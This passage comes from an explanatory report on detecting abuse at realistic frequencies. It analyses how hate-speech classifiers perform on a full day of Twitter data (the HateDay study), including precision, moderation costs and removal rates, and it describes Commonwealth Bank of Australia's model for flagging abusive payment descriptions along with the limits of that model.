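The filter performs equally well in both cases. The difference comes entirely from what the former partner knows.

Developers can also train a classifier to detect a code meant for the public, because many people have to know it and it will therefore appear in many posts. A code that only two people know may never appear in training data, and it can consist of correctly spelled, ordinary words, as some coercive messages do. For example, the name of a street where one person attacked the other could serve as a threat.

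*Closeness communication bias increased egocentrism among friends versus strangers* reports experiments in which people tried to convey particular meanings with ambiguous phrases. They overestimated their success more with a friend or spouse than with a stranger. Some private disguises will therefore fail, even when the sender is confident that the recipient will understand. But the experiments measured overconfidence, and a friend may still understand more than a stranger does.

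Researchers could test the inference directly by asking pairs of friends and pairs of strangers to send each other messages that a filter would miss. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) cite similar experiments in which partners tried to conceal what they were referring to from people who could overhear them. Here, the filter would take the place of the person overhearing.

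## One full day of Twitter: detection at real frequency

Most experiments so far used datasets in which a large share of the messages were abusive. On a real service nearly all messages are harmless, and that alone can greatly reduce the precision of a classifier that looks accurate.

If 290 of 100,000 tweets are hateful, a classifier with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate finds 261 of the hateful tweets and wrongly flags 1,994 of the other 99,710. Only about 12% of its flags are correct. On a test set that was half hateful, the same classifier would have a precision of 98%.

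### Why rarity lowers precision

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives the general relationship:

odds that a flagged tweet is hateful = odds that any tweet is hateful × (recall ÷ false positive rate)

In the example, the odds that any tweet is hateful are 290 to 99,710, or about 0.003. A flag from the classifier multiplies these odds by 45, the recall (0.90) divided by the false positive rate (0.02). This raises them to only 0.13, or 13 correct flags for every 100 false alarms. For half of the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.26%.

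The problem is worse for the most serious messages because they are even rarer. If 25 tweets in 100,000 called for violence against a group, a classifier with the same error rates would find 22 or 23 of them, but its precision would be about 1%.

### 540,000 tweets from September 2022

The figure of 290 in 100,000 comes from a representative sample. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation on Twitter* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) used a collection of all 375 million public tweets and retweets from one 24-hour period around 21 September 2022. Other researchers had collected each tweet about ten minutes after it appeared.

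The team sampled tweets from this collection for eight languages and for four countries where most tweets are in English: the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya. For each of these 12 groups, they took 30,000 original tweets at random and another 15,000 chosen in proportion to early engagement (likes, replies, retweets and quotations), for a total of 540,000 tweets. The labels are available as a dataset called HateDay.

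Three annotators labeled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's policy at the time, and the final label was set by majority vote. A tweet counted as hateful if it directly attacked a protected group or encouraged violence against it. Insults and profanity with no such target counted as offensive. The lead researcher then checked every tweet that at least one annotator had called hateful. Agreement among the annotators was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.50.

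In the random samples for the eight languages, 706 of 240,000 tweets were hateful (0.29%), and 60 of those were violent (0.025% of all tweets). Another version of the paper gives 0.42% for hateful tweets, but these counts support the lower figure. The share of hateful tweets ranged from 0.11% in Portuguese to 0.60% in French. Someone who reads 200 tweets a day would see a hateful one about every five days in Portuguese and more than one a day in French.

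Hateful tweets were a small percentage of the total, but Tonneau and colleagues estimate that people posted about 225,000 of them in the eight languages that day, including 11,000 violent ones.

### Five months later

In February 2023, the researchers checked which tweets were still available. Of the 706 hateful ones, 144 (20%) were gone. Twitter had suspended the accounts behind 61 of these. The other 83 were deleted individually, and the data do not show whether Twitter or the user deleted them.

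Hateful tweets were no more likely to disappear than neutral ones from similar accounts in the same language. Scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and sexual content was 17 points more likely. In the four country samples, hateful tweets disappeared somewhat more often than others, but India accounted for most of the difference. Violent tweets disappeared at the same rate as other hateful ones. However, there were only 60 violent tweets, so the comparison could easily have missed a ten-point difference.

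Twitter might have removed the worst tweets in the ten minutes before collection. To check, the researchers searched the whole day's tweets for nine phrases that call outright for killing Jews, black people or Muslims. The search found 90 tweets, and the researchers read them and judged only five to be real calls for violence. Those five show that Twitter had not removed even all of the most obvious cases. Although the researchers had chosen the most explicit phrases they could devise, the list's precision was only 6%, which shows how badly a word list can do at real frequency.

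### Classifiers as judges

Tonneau and colleagues then tested whether existing models could find the hateful tweets. They ran up to five of the most downloaded open classifiers for each language, along with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Perspective's score for attacks on identity. They did not train any of the models further on the tweets.

For models that output a score, the main measure was average precision. To calculate it, a researcher sorts the tweets by score, goes down the list, notes the precision at each hateful tweet, and averages these figures. If the only three hateful tweets are in positions 1, 4 and 10, the precisions are 1/1, 2/4 and 3/10, and the average precision is 0.60. A random order gives an average precision roughly equal to the share of hateful tweets, here about 0.003.

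| Language | Hateful tweets in 30,000 | Best average precision |
|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 0.31 |
| Spanish | 97 | 0.28 |
| Portuguese | 32 | 0.21 |
| German | 74 | 0.12 |
| English | 58 | 0.11 |
| Arabic | 76 | 0.08 |
| Indonesian | 37 | 0.08 |
| Turkish | 151 | 0.02 |

Perspective, which closes at the end of December 2026, had the best score in all eight languages. Its English score was more than 50 times what a random order would give, but no threshold in any language produced both high precision and high recall.

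Detection was worse in English than in four other European languages, even though English has the most training data. It was worst in Turkish, where annotators agreed with one another most, so unclear labels probably don't explain the result. Some figures are uncertain because the samples contained so few hateful tweets, especially in Portuguese and Indonesian.

GPT-5.1, which is now an old model, reached high recall only at very low precision. This may be partly due to the prompt, which defined hate to include "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group, while the annotators were looking for direct attacks and incitement. Hate is so rare that if another 1% of tweets contained subtle negativity, a model that followed the prompt perfectly would have a precision of at most 22% against the annotators' labels. The model also had to answer with only a 1 or 0, so there was no score with which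 to set a stricter threshold.

### What the false alarms contained

To find out what lowered precision, the researchers read the non-hateful tweets among the highest-scoring 0.5% in each language. Tweets that were offensive but not hateful made up 38% of this 0.5% on average and often outnumbered the hateful ones. Most of the other false alarms quoted or mentioned hate speech, or would have been hateful only in a particular context or with a slightly different spelling.

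These are largely the same mistakes that HateCheck exposes with invented sentences, but in different proportions. Ordinary rudeness is much more common on Twitter than hate speech, so a classifier that even occasionally mistakes rudeness for hate speech will produce more false alarms than correct flags.

As with HateCheck, some of these errors would be correct flags under rules that ban all personal abuse. An operator with such rules would see higher precision than these results suggest, although the study doesn't measure how much higher.

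### Classifiers as sorters

A classifier too unreliable to remove tweets may still be good for ranking them for human review. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. In the example of 100,000 tweets, a reviewer who read the 3,200 highest-scoring tweets would find about 145 of the 290 hateful ones, or one in every 22 tweets read. A reviewer who read tweets at random would find one in every 345.

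The classifier would be far too inaccurate to remove tweets automatically, because more than 95% of the removals would be wrong. It could still flag tweets for human review, where the same errors would only take up reviewers' time.

Detection requires scoring every tweet, and small trained classifiers are fast enough to do it. *PersonaHate* (2026) reports that one such model checked 520 posts a second on a single graphics processor, 96 times as fast as Claude Opus 4.6, a large general model. At that speed, three processors could score in a day all of the roughly 100 million original tweets posted in the eight languages that day, and people's time costs more than the computing.

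### The last hateful tweets cost the most to find

In *NAIJAHATE*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) measured how quickly the returns from reviewing more tweets diminish on Nigerian Twitter. In a random sample of 30,000 tweets, 49 were hateful (0.16%). Their best models had an average precision of 83% to 90% on test sets enriched with hateful tweets, but only 34% on the random sample.

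If reviewers read the 1% of tweets that the team's own classifier ranked highest, they would catch 60% of the hateful ones. Reading the top 10% would catch 76%. Nigerian users posted about 920,000 tweets a day in 2023, of which about 1,500 would be hateful at the rate found in the sample. The top 9,200 tweets would therefore contain about 900 hateful ones, or one in ten. The next 83,000 would contain only about 240, or one in 345, which is less than twice the rate among tweets picked at random. The exact percentages are uncertain because they are based on only 49 hateful examples, but the drop is too steep to be due to chance alone.

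Local training data made a large difference. Perspective had an average precision of 4% on the random sample, and a model fine-tuned on American posts had less than 1%. That model had learned from the American data to react to an antisemitic slur that is also part of an ordinary greeting in Hausa, a major Nigerian language. The best models were trained on about 4,000 labelled Nigerian tweets and reached 34%.

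A word list could not have replaced this training, because about 94% of the hateful tweets in the random sample contained none of the keywords the team had used to search for training examples.

### How many reviewers, and at what cost

For the eight languages, Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which a classifier sorts the tweets and people review them from the top. The number of tweets they can cover is:

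tweets reviewed per day = moderators × tweets per hour × hours per day ÷ reviewers per tweet

In the main simulation, each moderator reads 100 tweets an hour for eight hours, and three moderators read every tweet. Each moderator therefore adds about 267 reviewed tweets a day. Platforms commonly use fewer than three readers per tweet, but the researchers chose three because their own annotators often disagreed.

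The simulation has two possible goals. One is to catch as many hateful tweets as possible. The other is to prevent as much exposure to them as possible, measured by the engagement they receive in their first ten minutes. For the second goal, the system sorts tweets by:

hate score × log(1 + engagement)

This favours tweets that are already spreading. Two thirds of the hateful tweets had no engagement in their first ten minutes, and 11% received 80% of the engagement, so a system can prevent most exposure without finding most of the hateful tweets.

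Twitter had far too few moderators for either goal. The researchers used the moderator counts Twitter reported for six of the languages in 2023 and assumed that 31% of the moderators' work concerned hate speech. On average, those moderators could have prevented about a quarter of the exposure to hateful tweets. They could have reviewed about 25% of hateful tweets in German but only about 1% in Spanish.

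The table shows the yearly cost of reaching 80% in all eight languages, as a share of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion. The first row is the main simulation.

| Reviewers per tweet | Tweets per hour | Preventing 80% of exposure | Catching 80% of hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 7.9% | 16.6% |
| 3 | 200 | 4.0% | 8.3% |
| 1 | 100 | 2.6% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 200 | 1.3% | 2.8% |

Another version of the paper gives the cost of preventing 80% of exposure as 2.9%, but the detailed calculations support 7.9%, or roughly $400 million a year for about 21,700 moderators. Catching 80% of hateful tweets would require about 26,700 moderators, who would review about seven million tweets a day to find 180,000 hateful ones.

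In some respects these estimates are too low, because they cover wages but not management, training or offices, and assume that reviewers recognise every hateful tweet and act before it spreads. Wages vary from $20 an hour for English to $4.53 for Arabic, which the researchers priced at Egyptian rates. The figures for single languages are rougher. In German, preventing 80% of exposure would cost more than catching 80% of hateful tweets ($20.7 million against $13.6 million), the reverse of the overall pattern.

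### Lack of money or lack of technology

From these results, Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate speech persists because of how platforms allocate moderation resources, not because of "an inherent limit of detection". They compare the costs with the largest fines regulators can impose for failing to deal with harmful content, which are 6% of worldwide revenue in the European Union and 10% in the United Kingdom. The cost for all eight languages, 7.9% of revenue, falls between the two. But neither law covers the whole world, and preventing 80% of exposure would cost 1.3% of revenue for English alone and 0.8% for French and German together.

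Twitter's treatment of the clearest cases supports this conclusion. Tweets that all three annotators had called hateful were no more likely to disappear than those that only one had. Several explicit calls for violence were still online after five months, although recognising them requires no advance in language models. Twitter also acted against scams much more often than against hate, even though the annotators agreed less about what counted as a scam.

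Yet the classifier results show real technical limits, which the cost estimates already reflect. Moderators would have to read about 40 tweets for each hateful one they caught because the classifiers rank so many harmless tweets near the top of the queue. With a better classifier, fewer moderators could catch as many hateful tweets. Arabic and Turkish, where detection is among the worst, account for much of the total cost. The conclusion is therefore convincing for blatant hate and for languages such as French and German, but weaker for Arabic and Turkish, where a platform would have to spend heavily to make up for poor models.

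Comparing costs with maximum fines also shows only that a platform could afford moderators, not that paying them would be cheaper than risking a penalty. The European Commission issued its first fine under its new rules in December 2025, against X (formerly Twitter) for breaching transparency rules. The fine was €120 million, well below the $400 million a year in the main simulation.

The simulation also leaves out an obvious way to save money by having an LLM check the top of the queue before people see it. GPT-5.1's low precision would matter less there, since the model would only have to dismiss a good share of the harmless tweets without losing many hateful ones. At the 1.2 to 1.6 cents a post that Majumdar and colleagues paid for LLM judgements on Bluesky, checking seven million tweets a day would cost $31 million to $42 million a year, or less than 1% of Twitter's revenue. If this halved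 the number of tweets people had to read, it would save about ten times its cost. Nobody has tested this on the HateDay tweets, so the size of the saving is a guess.

### One day, one network, one kind of abuse

These tweets come from one day in 2022, about a month before Elon Musk bought Twitter. The share of hate speech can change with the news and with a network's rules, and the cost estimates change with it. The finding that most hate speech stays online seems less tied to that day. The Jerusalem Post's *Antisemitic social media content often stays online despite users flagging* reports removal rates of about 19% for antisemitic posts that users had formally flagged and 18% for those they had not. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *X’s Enforcement Gaps on Dehumanization and Threats of Violence Against Muslims* (2026) also found that X applied its rules inconsistently.

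The detection results may be more out of date. The study tested one LLM with one short prompt, and newer models given a full policy might do considerably better. The open classifiers were the most popular in August 2024, and the Nigerian results suggest that fine-tuning on a few thousand local tweets would have improved them. Both changes could lower the false positive rate, which matters most when hate is rare, though neither would remove the effect of rarity.

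The study is also of little help with private harassment. It covers public posts that attack protected groups, so a message such as "I know which school your daughter goes to" would not count as hateful. The formula that makes review manageable would also work badly for such messages. A tweet with no engagement gets a sorting score of zero, because log(1) is 0, and goes to the back of the queue however threatening it is. This makes sense when the aim is to protect a large audience. But a private threat has an audience of one, so a service that carries private messages would have to sort its queue by the likely harm to the recipient.

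## Abuse in bank payment descriptions: a system in use

An abuser can threaten somebody through a bank transfer of one cent, because the recipient sees whatever the sender types in the payment description. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's biggest retail bank, uses a word list to block some of these messages and a trained model to look for sustained abuse. Its data scientists have published a description of the model and its results on a month of real payments.

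### Threats at a cent each

Australia's New Payments Platform, introduced in 2018, moves money between banks in real time. A sender can attach a description of up to 280 characters, the length of a standard tweet (Leontjeva, Richards and colleagues, *Detection of Abuse in Financial Transaction Descriptions Using Machine Learning*, 2023). The sender doesn't need the recipient's account number if the recipient has registered a phone number or email address as a "PayID".

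Payments can therefore reach someone who has blocked the sender everywhere else. Commonwealth Bank's *AI war against 'one cent' family violence perpetrators* (2026) describes a man who sent his former partner a few hundred payments with threats and abuse in the descriptions. She had blocked his number and social media accounts and moved house. The payments cost him $2.38, enough for 238 messages at a cent each.

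In three months of payments, the bank found more than 8,000 customers who had received several small deposits with potentially abusive descriptions. The messages ranged from jokes with swearing to serious threats, so not all of these customers were victims of abuse. The bank's own accounts of the discovery differ. Leontjeva and colleagues date it to early 2020, while Commonwealth Bank's *Our Approach to Adopting AI* (2025) dates it to 2019. Yallop (2025), in *One million abusive transactions blocked*, gives 8,000 as the number of messages, not customers.

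### The word filter

In 2020, the bank banned the use of its digital services to stalk, harass or intimidate anyone. It also introduced a filter on its app and website that blocks payments if the description contains a listed word. The sender can reword the description and try again, so the payment can still go through. This matters when an abuser adds insults to a child support payment that the recipient needs.

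Leontjeva and colleagues report that such filters greatly reduced profanity and some abuse but did not stop serious abuse, because senders learned to evade them. They disguised "unblock", for example, as "un-block" or "u.n.b.l.o.c.k". Senders probably used this inoffensive word so often because they were demanding that the recipient unblock them elsewhere.

The bank's deputy chief executive, David Cohen, told a parliamentary committee in 2021 that the filter was "quite easy" to get around. According to iTnews' *CBA turns to machine learning to combat abusive messaging*, the filter also missed messages such as "I'm standing outside your house".

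### Why the model judges pairs of people

A single payment description often isn't enough to tell whether a message is abusive. Leontjeva and colleagues give the example of "I love you", which is probably affectionate when sent once but is harassment when sent every five minutes to someone who has asked the sender to stop.

Judging all of a sender's payments together would dilute the signs of abuse if the sender harasses only one person but also pays rent and splits bills with friends.

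The model therefore classifies each pair of sender and recipient, using a month of payments. Payments in the opposite direction form a separate pair. If a man threatens both his former wife and their child, the model can flag two cases.

### How a pair gets its score

The system turns each payment into a set of numbers, then combines the numbers for all payments within a pair. The table shows the main ones.

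| Type of information | Recorded for each payment | How the system combines a month of payments |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Seven scores from Detoxify, including threat and insult | Sum |
| Emotion | Seven scores from a small transformer, including anger, fear and love | Mean |
| Sentiment | Four scores from VADER, a dictionary that rates words as positive or negative | Maximum |
| Length and spacing | Length of the description, number of words, longest word, proportion of word breaks | Minimum, median and maximum |
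| Style | Upper-case, lower-case and mixed-case words, punctuation | Mean |
| Payment | Amount | Mean |

The system also counts the payments in the month, the payments on the busiest day and the days on which the sender paid.

Adding up the toxicity scores takes repetition into account. Suppose one sender writes a single message with a threat score of 0.95, and another writes 100 messages that each score 0.05. The sums are 0.95 and 5, so the second sender stands out even though none of their messages looks threatening on its own. But two friends who often swear at each other can also build up a high sum, so the model needs other information to recognise them.

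Some of the numbers can reveal attempts to avoid the word filter. "U.n.b.l.o.c.k" contains six full stops, which is unusual for a payment description. Leontjeva and colleagues included the proportion of word breaks because it helps identify messages whose senders removed the spaces. A disguise that gets a word past the filter may therefore make the message easier for the model to detect, although the researchers didn't test disguised messages separately.

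The system then calculates the same numbers for payments in the opposite direction. Leontjeva and colleagues expected this to help because people often avoid replying to an abuser, while friends who are joking tend to answer.

A random forest uses all of these numbers to score the pair. It combines the results of many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data. Specialists in customer vulnerability then review the highest-scoring pairs and decide what to do. The model scores payments periodically, after they have gone through, so unlike the word filter, it can't stop a message from reaching its recipient.

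### The labelled pairs

Leontjeva and colleagues trained and tested the model on 1,039 pairs from July 2021 to January 2022. Domestic violence experts had labelled 283 of them highly abusive. The definition considered both severity and volume, and covered repeated abusive, degrading or hateful comments, threats of physical or sexual violence, threats of self-harm, endangering or distressing a child, and repeated or unwanted sexual requests.

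The experts had an agreement score of 87%. If this is the percentage of pairs on which they agreed, Cohen's kappa is about 0.67, because two people who each labelled a random 27% of the pairs abusive would agree about 60% of the time.

Some of the 756 non-abusive pairs were chosen at random. Others were people who used payments to chat or send each other song lyrics. An ordinary payment description is often a word or two, such as "rent", so without these conversations the model might have learned to flag any pair with long messages.

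The test used five-fold cross-validation, in which researchers divide the data into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on each part. No sender-recipient pair appeared in both training and test data. But the same sender could have appeared in both with different recipients, so the model may have gained a little from recognising a sender's habits.

### What the language models added

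In the table below, "language scores" are the toxicity, emotion and sentiment scores. "Text form" covers length, spacing and style, and "payment details" covers amounts, dates and frequency.

| Information used | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | 57.5% | 66.6% | 0.614 | 0.731 |
| Text form | 61.5% | 68.6% | 0.645 | 0.748 |
| Language scores | 61.8% | 74.0% | 0.670 | 0.766 |
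| Text form and payment details | 65.7% | 72.1% | 0.683 | 0.790 |
| All three | 65.9% | 73.0% | 0.690 | 0.795 |
| All three, with replies | 67.8% | 73.8% | 0.703 | 0.800 |

For comparison, flagging every pair would give an F1 of 0.43.

The language scores were the most useful of the three groups on their own, but a model that used only text form and payment details, with no measure of what the words meant, did slightly better. Adding the language scores to that model raised F1 by 0.007. Recall rose by 0.9 percentage points, which is two or three of the 283 abusive pairs. Information about replies raised F1 by a further 0.013. Leontjeva and colleagues don't report how much results varied between runs, so both gains could be due to chance.

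The language scores also include VADER, a dictionary of rated words and not a neural network, so the results don't isolate what the two transformers contributed.

These results also don't show the limit of what language models can do. The bank used Detoxify and the emotion model without fine-tuning them on payment descriptions, and kept only a few scores from each message. Adding and averaging those scores also loses the order of events, such as a request to stop followed by 50 more messages. Leontjeva and colleagues suggest giving the classifier BERT's own vectors once they have enough labelled pairs. A current LLM could read a month of messages in order, at least for the highest-ranked pairs.

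Leontjeva and colleagues did not compare their model with any other system, including the bank's word list, so the results can't show how much better the model is than a list. These pairs would also have been a poor test of the list, because the filter was already running when the bank collected them. Messages sent from the bank's own app had presumably got past the filter, so the list would have looked worse than it is.

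### The 50 highest scores in February 2022

Abusive pairs made up 27% of the labelled data, but Leontjeva and colleagues say that fewer than 0.0005% of cases in a real month are abusive. The cross-validation results imply that the model wrongly flagged about 13% of the non-abusive pairs. With the same error rates, a real month would produce at least 35,000 false alarms for each abusive pair found. The real false positive rate should be lower, because the labelled data deliberately included conversations that were hard to classify. A fixed threshold that worked well on the labelled pairs could still overwhelm the reviewers.

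The bank instead ranks the pairs by score, and reviewers work down from the top. To test this, Leontjeva and colleagues ran the best model on all payments from February 2022, a month not in the training data, and had the 50 highest-scoring pairs checked by hand. Thirty-five were highly abusive, including all of the first 25. The first false alarm was at rank 26, and precision in the second half of the list was 40%.

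This is a strong result for choosing which cases to review first, but the model's recall is unknown because nobody checked the pairs below rank 50. The paper also doesn't give the total number of pairs. If the bank had 10 million pairs that month and 0.0005% were abusive, there would have been 50 abusive pairs, and the model would have placed 70% of them in the top 50. With 100 million pairs and the same share, there would have been 500, and the top 50 would have contained only 7% of them.

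Answering the question with random checks would take a lot of work. At five abusive pairs in a million, reviewers would have to read the payments of about 200,000 pairs to find one. The 0.0005% figure is also uncertain, since the bank can count only the abuse that somebody has found. If the model and the word list both miss a common kind of coercion, the true share is higher.

Retraining may not correct such a gap. *Our Approach to Adopting AI* explains that the bank regularly retrains the model on cases reviewers have confirmed as abusive. Reviewers mostly see cases the model ranks highly, so a kind of abuse that it consistently ranks low may never enter the training data.

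### What the later figures count

The bank has published several figures since the model began operating in 2021. The table gives them as the bank reported them.

| Published | Payments blocked | Cases for review |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Over 100,000 in three months | 229 senders in three months |
| August 2023 | Close to 400,000 a year | About 1,500 senders a year |
| November 2023 | Nearly 1 million since 2020 | More than 1,500 cases a year |
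| December 2025 | Not given | Over 3,600 cases a year |
| February 2026 | More than 1 million since 2020 | About 3,600 transactions a year |

The two columns measure different systems. Commonwealth Bank's November 2023 announcement said that the word filter blocked the payments and the model identified the high-risk cases. Other accounts merge the two. The February 2026 article says that the AI model learned to block certain words and that the technology had stopped more than a million messages. iTnews' *CBA to pilot transaction abuse referrals to NSW police* says that the model detected the 400,000 payments that the filter blocked each year. American Banker's *How one bank uses generative AI to fight domestic abuse* calls the system generative, but the published model generates no text. The million blocked messages show how much abuse the bank's word filter stops, and they are not evidence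 that the trained model is accurate.

The rise from 1,500 to 3,600 also does not show that abuse has more than doubled. The units vary between senders, cases and transactions, and one case can involve hundreds of transactions. Yallop, writing for the bank in December 2025, still quotes a figure of over 1,500 cases a year. The number of reviewers also limits how many cases the bank can examine. If its team went from reviewing 125 cases a month to 300, the bank would report the same increase even if the amount of abuse had not changed. The bank has not published the share of the 3,600 that reviewers confirmed as abusive, and the February 2022 test suggests that precision is lower further down the list.

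The total for blocked payments is also hard to interpret. At 400,000 a year, the total would have reached about 1.9 million by February 2026, but the bank still said "more than 1 million". Either blocks became much less frequent or the bank was using an old total.

The abuse is not becoming less frequent, according to the February 2026 article. Angela MacMillan, the bank's customer advocate, says the bank is blocking payments and intervening in serious cases at a higher rate, and she links the problem to rising domestic violence in Australia. The system may therefore be protecting individual customers without reducing how often people try to send abusive messages.

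### Coercion in ordinary words

MacMillan gives an example with no abusive words: "you looked beautiful in your purple jumper at the train station this morning". The message is a compliment if it comes from a partner, but if it comes from a man whom the recipient has left and blocked, it means that he was watching her. Brooks (2026), in *How AI is helping Australia’s biggest bank stop domestic violence perpetrators*, gives another example, "Have you taken out the dogs today?", and explains that such messages can make a person feel unable to escape.

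The bank's language scores could be misleading for the message about the jumper, because VADER rates "beautiful" as positive and an emotion model might detect love or joy.

The payment data can supply some of the context the text lacks. A one-cent payment has no obvious purpose except to deliver the message. If the sender makes 30 of them in a week and gets no reply, the pattern looks like harassment even if every description is friendly. Payment details alone gave an F1 of 0.614 on the labelled pairs, so they carry information about abuse.

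This works only when the sender repeats the behaviour. A single message about the jumper, attached to a normal payment, would leave almost no pattern to detect. The bank's definition of high-risk abuse may also leave out some of these messages, because it doesn't mention surveillance. An expert could interpret the jumper message as a threat of violence, but it doesn't clearly fit any of the listed categories. If experts labelled similar pairs non-abusive, the model would have learned to classify them that way. The examples show why the bank needed more than a word list, but it has not published how often the model finds coercion of this kind.

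A longer period might reveal patterns of abuse that develop more slowly. Brooks reports that the bank monitors a case for one to three months, and the public version of the software includes one-month and three-month models. The evidence that three months works better is unclear. The software's documentation, *Abuse in Transaction Description Detection (AITD)*, gives the three-month model an F1 of 0.703 and the one-month model 0.689. But all five figures for the three-month model are identical to those Leontjeva and colleagues reported for one month of data with replies, and Leontjeva and colleagues had listed a longer history as a future improvement.

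### The risks of acting and of doing nothing

Leontjeva and colleagues warn that acting and failing to act can both be dangerous. If the bank does nothing, the abuse continues and the messages stay in the recipient's records. A person can delete a text message, but a payment description may appear on printed statements. Years later, the recipient may have to show those statements when applying for a loan, and read the threats again.

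Acting on a correct flag carries risks as well. A sender who receives a warning letter learns that the bank has noticed, and may assume that the recipient complained and retaliate. The recipient may also know things that the bank doesn't, such as whether the sender has a key to the house. The bank therefore has good reason to contact the recipient first and, according to *Our Approach to Adopting AI*, to obtain consent before it sends a letter or restricts the sender's access.

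A false alarm could harm both the sender and the recipient. A call from the bank about domestic abuse would upset a couple who had only been exchanging song lyrics. The most severe penalty is closing the sender's account, which Leontjeva and colleagues consider much more serious than a ban from a social network, because people need a bank account to receive wages and pay bills. The model therefore only selects cases for people to examine.

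In a 2023 announcement, Commonwealth Bank listed its possible responses. Staff can open a new account for the recipient that the sender doesn't know about, or disconnect the existing account from PayID so that the sender can no longer use a phone number or email address to make payments. They can also refer the recipient to support organisations. The bank can send the sender a warning letter, suspend their digital banking for three months or, in extreme cases, end the banking relationship.

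Some early evidence suggests that letters work. In 2021, Cohen said that the bank had sent about 40 letters to the worst offenders among the 229 senders it had reviewed, and that all the recipients had stopped sending abusive messages. But the number of letters was small, the follow-up was short, and the bank couldn't see whether the recipients had turned to another bank or another means of contact.

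### Involving the police

In September 2023, the bank planned to start a pilot in New South Wales. If it detected repeated abuse, its staff would ask the recipient whether to report the sender to the police. The recipient could also ask the bank to make a report. The recipient would still make the decision, but would not have to collect the evidence alone.

Banks also send reports of suspicious activity to AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency. In one case AUSTRAC describes, a major bank submitted two reports about a customer who used abusive language in payment descriptions. Police found that the customer was already subject to an apprehended violence order, a court order that protects a person from violence or harassment, and arrested the customer for breaching it. Identifying the breach required knowing about the order as well as reading the text, since even a friendly message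 can be a breach if the order forbids contact.

The Australian Public Service Commission's *Preventing misuse and criminal communication through payment text fields* lists arrests, welfare checks and confirmed breaches of protection orders among the results of this cooperation in 2022–23. It says that acting on the reports has "very likely saved lives". It doesn't give the number of cases or false reports, so it shows that detection can lead to useful action but not how often.

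### The public code

In November 2023, the bank and the software company H2O.ai released the model and its code for free. A bank needs to supply the description, sender, recipient, date and amount of each payment, and the program returns a score for each pair of sender and recipient.

According to the documentation, this version of the system scores a million payments in 3 hours and 40 minutes on a graphics processor, but takes 12 hours to score 100,000 without one. Commonwealth Bank monitors more than 20 million payments a day for fraud. If all of them had descriptions to score, the system would need at least four graphics processors running constantly. Many payments probably have no typed message, so the real requirement should be smaller.

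The release contains trained models but no training code, so another bank can score its payments immediately but can't easily adapt the model to its own customers. Leontjeva and colleagues list better coverage of foreign languages among the improvements they want to make, so a bank whose customers write in other languages would have particular reason to test the model before relying on it. It would have to label its own cases to do this, because the documented accuracy figures come from Commonwealth Bank's data.

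### What other banks have published

Australia's other large banks have published counts of blocked messages and accounts of individual cases, but no precision or recall. NAB (2025) describes a list of more than 1,300 words and phrases, which it keeps updating. The list had blocked over 580,000 messages since 2022, or about 14,000 a month, and the bank had sent around 530 warning letters, roughly one for every 1,100 blocked messages. Westpac reported blocking 21,000 messages since January 2021, sending 767 warning letters (one for every 27 blocked messages) and referring 54 customers to the authorities (The New Daily, 2021). The banks may have used different lists and standards for sending a letter, so a count of blocked messages is a poor measure of serious abuse.

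NAB's experience also shows that even a simple list can be hard to apply. In 2020, its chief executive told a parliamentary committee that payments entered and left the bank through about 50 channels, and that it had no way to block abusive descriptions across all of them, as iTnews reported in *NAB highlights technical hurdles filtering for abuse in transaction descriptions*. A filter in a bank's own app can't check what another bank's customers type.

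ANZ built an algorithm from warning signs published by AUSTRAC, such as many payments of very small amounts. iTnews' *ANZ develops algorithm to tackle abusive messaging in payments* reports that the algorithm identified possible imminent threats to life, which the bank passed on to the authorities, and that police caught one repeat sender after an internal investigation at the bank.

Banks have continued to change their rules in 2026. *Banks toughen financial abuse protections under new ABA guideline* (Martin, 2026) describes new guidance from the Australian Banking Association that calls for safer product design, staff training and easier ways for customers to disclose abuse. A month later, *Customer-owned banks move to stop products being used for abuse* (Martin, 2026) reported that 23 smaller lenders were rewriting their terms. Such terms give a bank grounds to act against a sender, but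 the bank still has to find the abuse.

iTnews' *Westpac turns to analytics to find abuse in transaction descriptions* describes a button Westpac has added that lets recipients report an abusive payment to a specialist team. The woman at the train station could use it to report the message about her jumper, because she knows what it means even if no classifier can detect the abuse. Some recipients will be too frightened to press the button, so it can't replace automatic detection. But the reports the bank does receive could help it estimate how much abuse its model misses. If 100 recipients reported sustained abuse and the model had already ranked 60 of those sender-recipient pairs high enough for review, its recall for abuse that people report would be about 60%.
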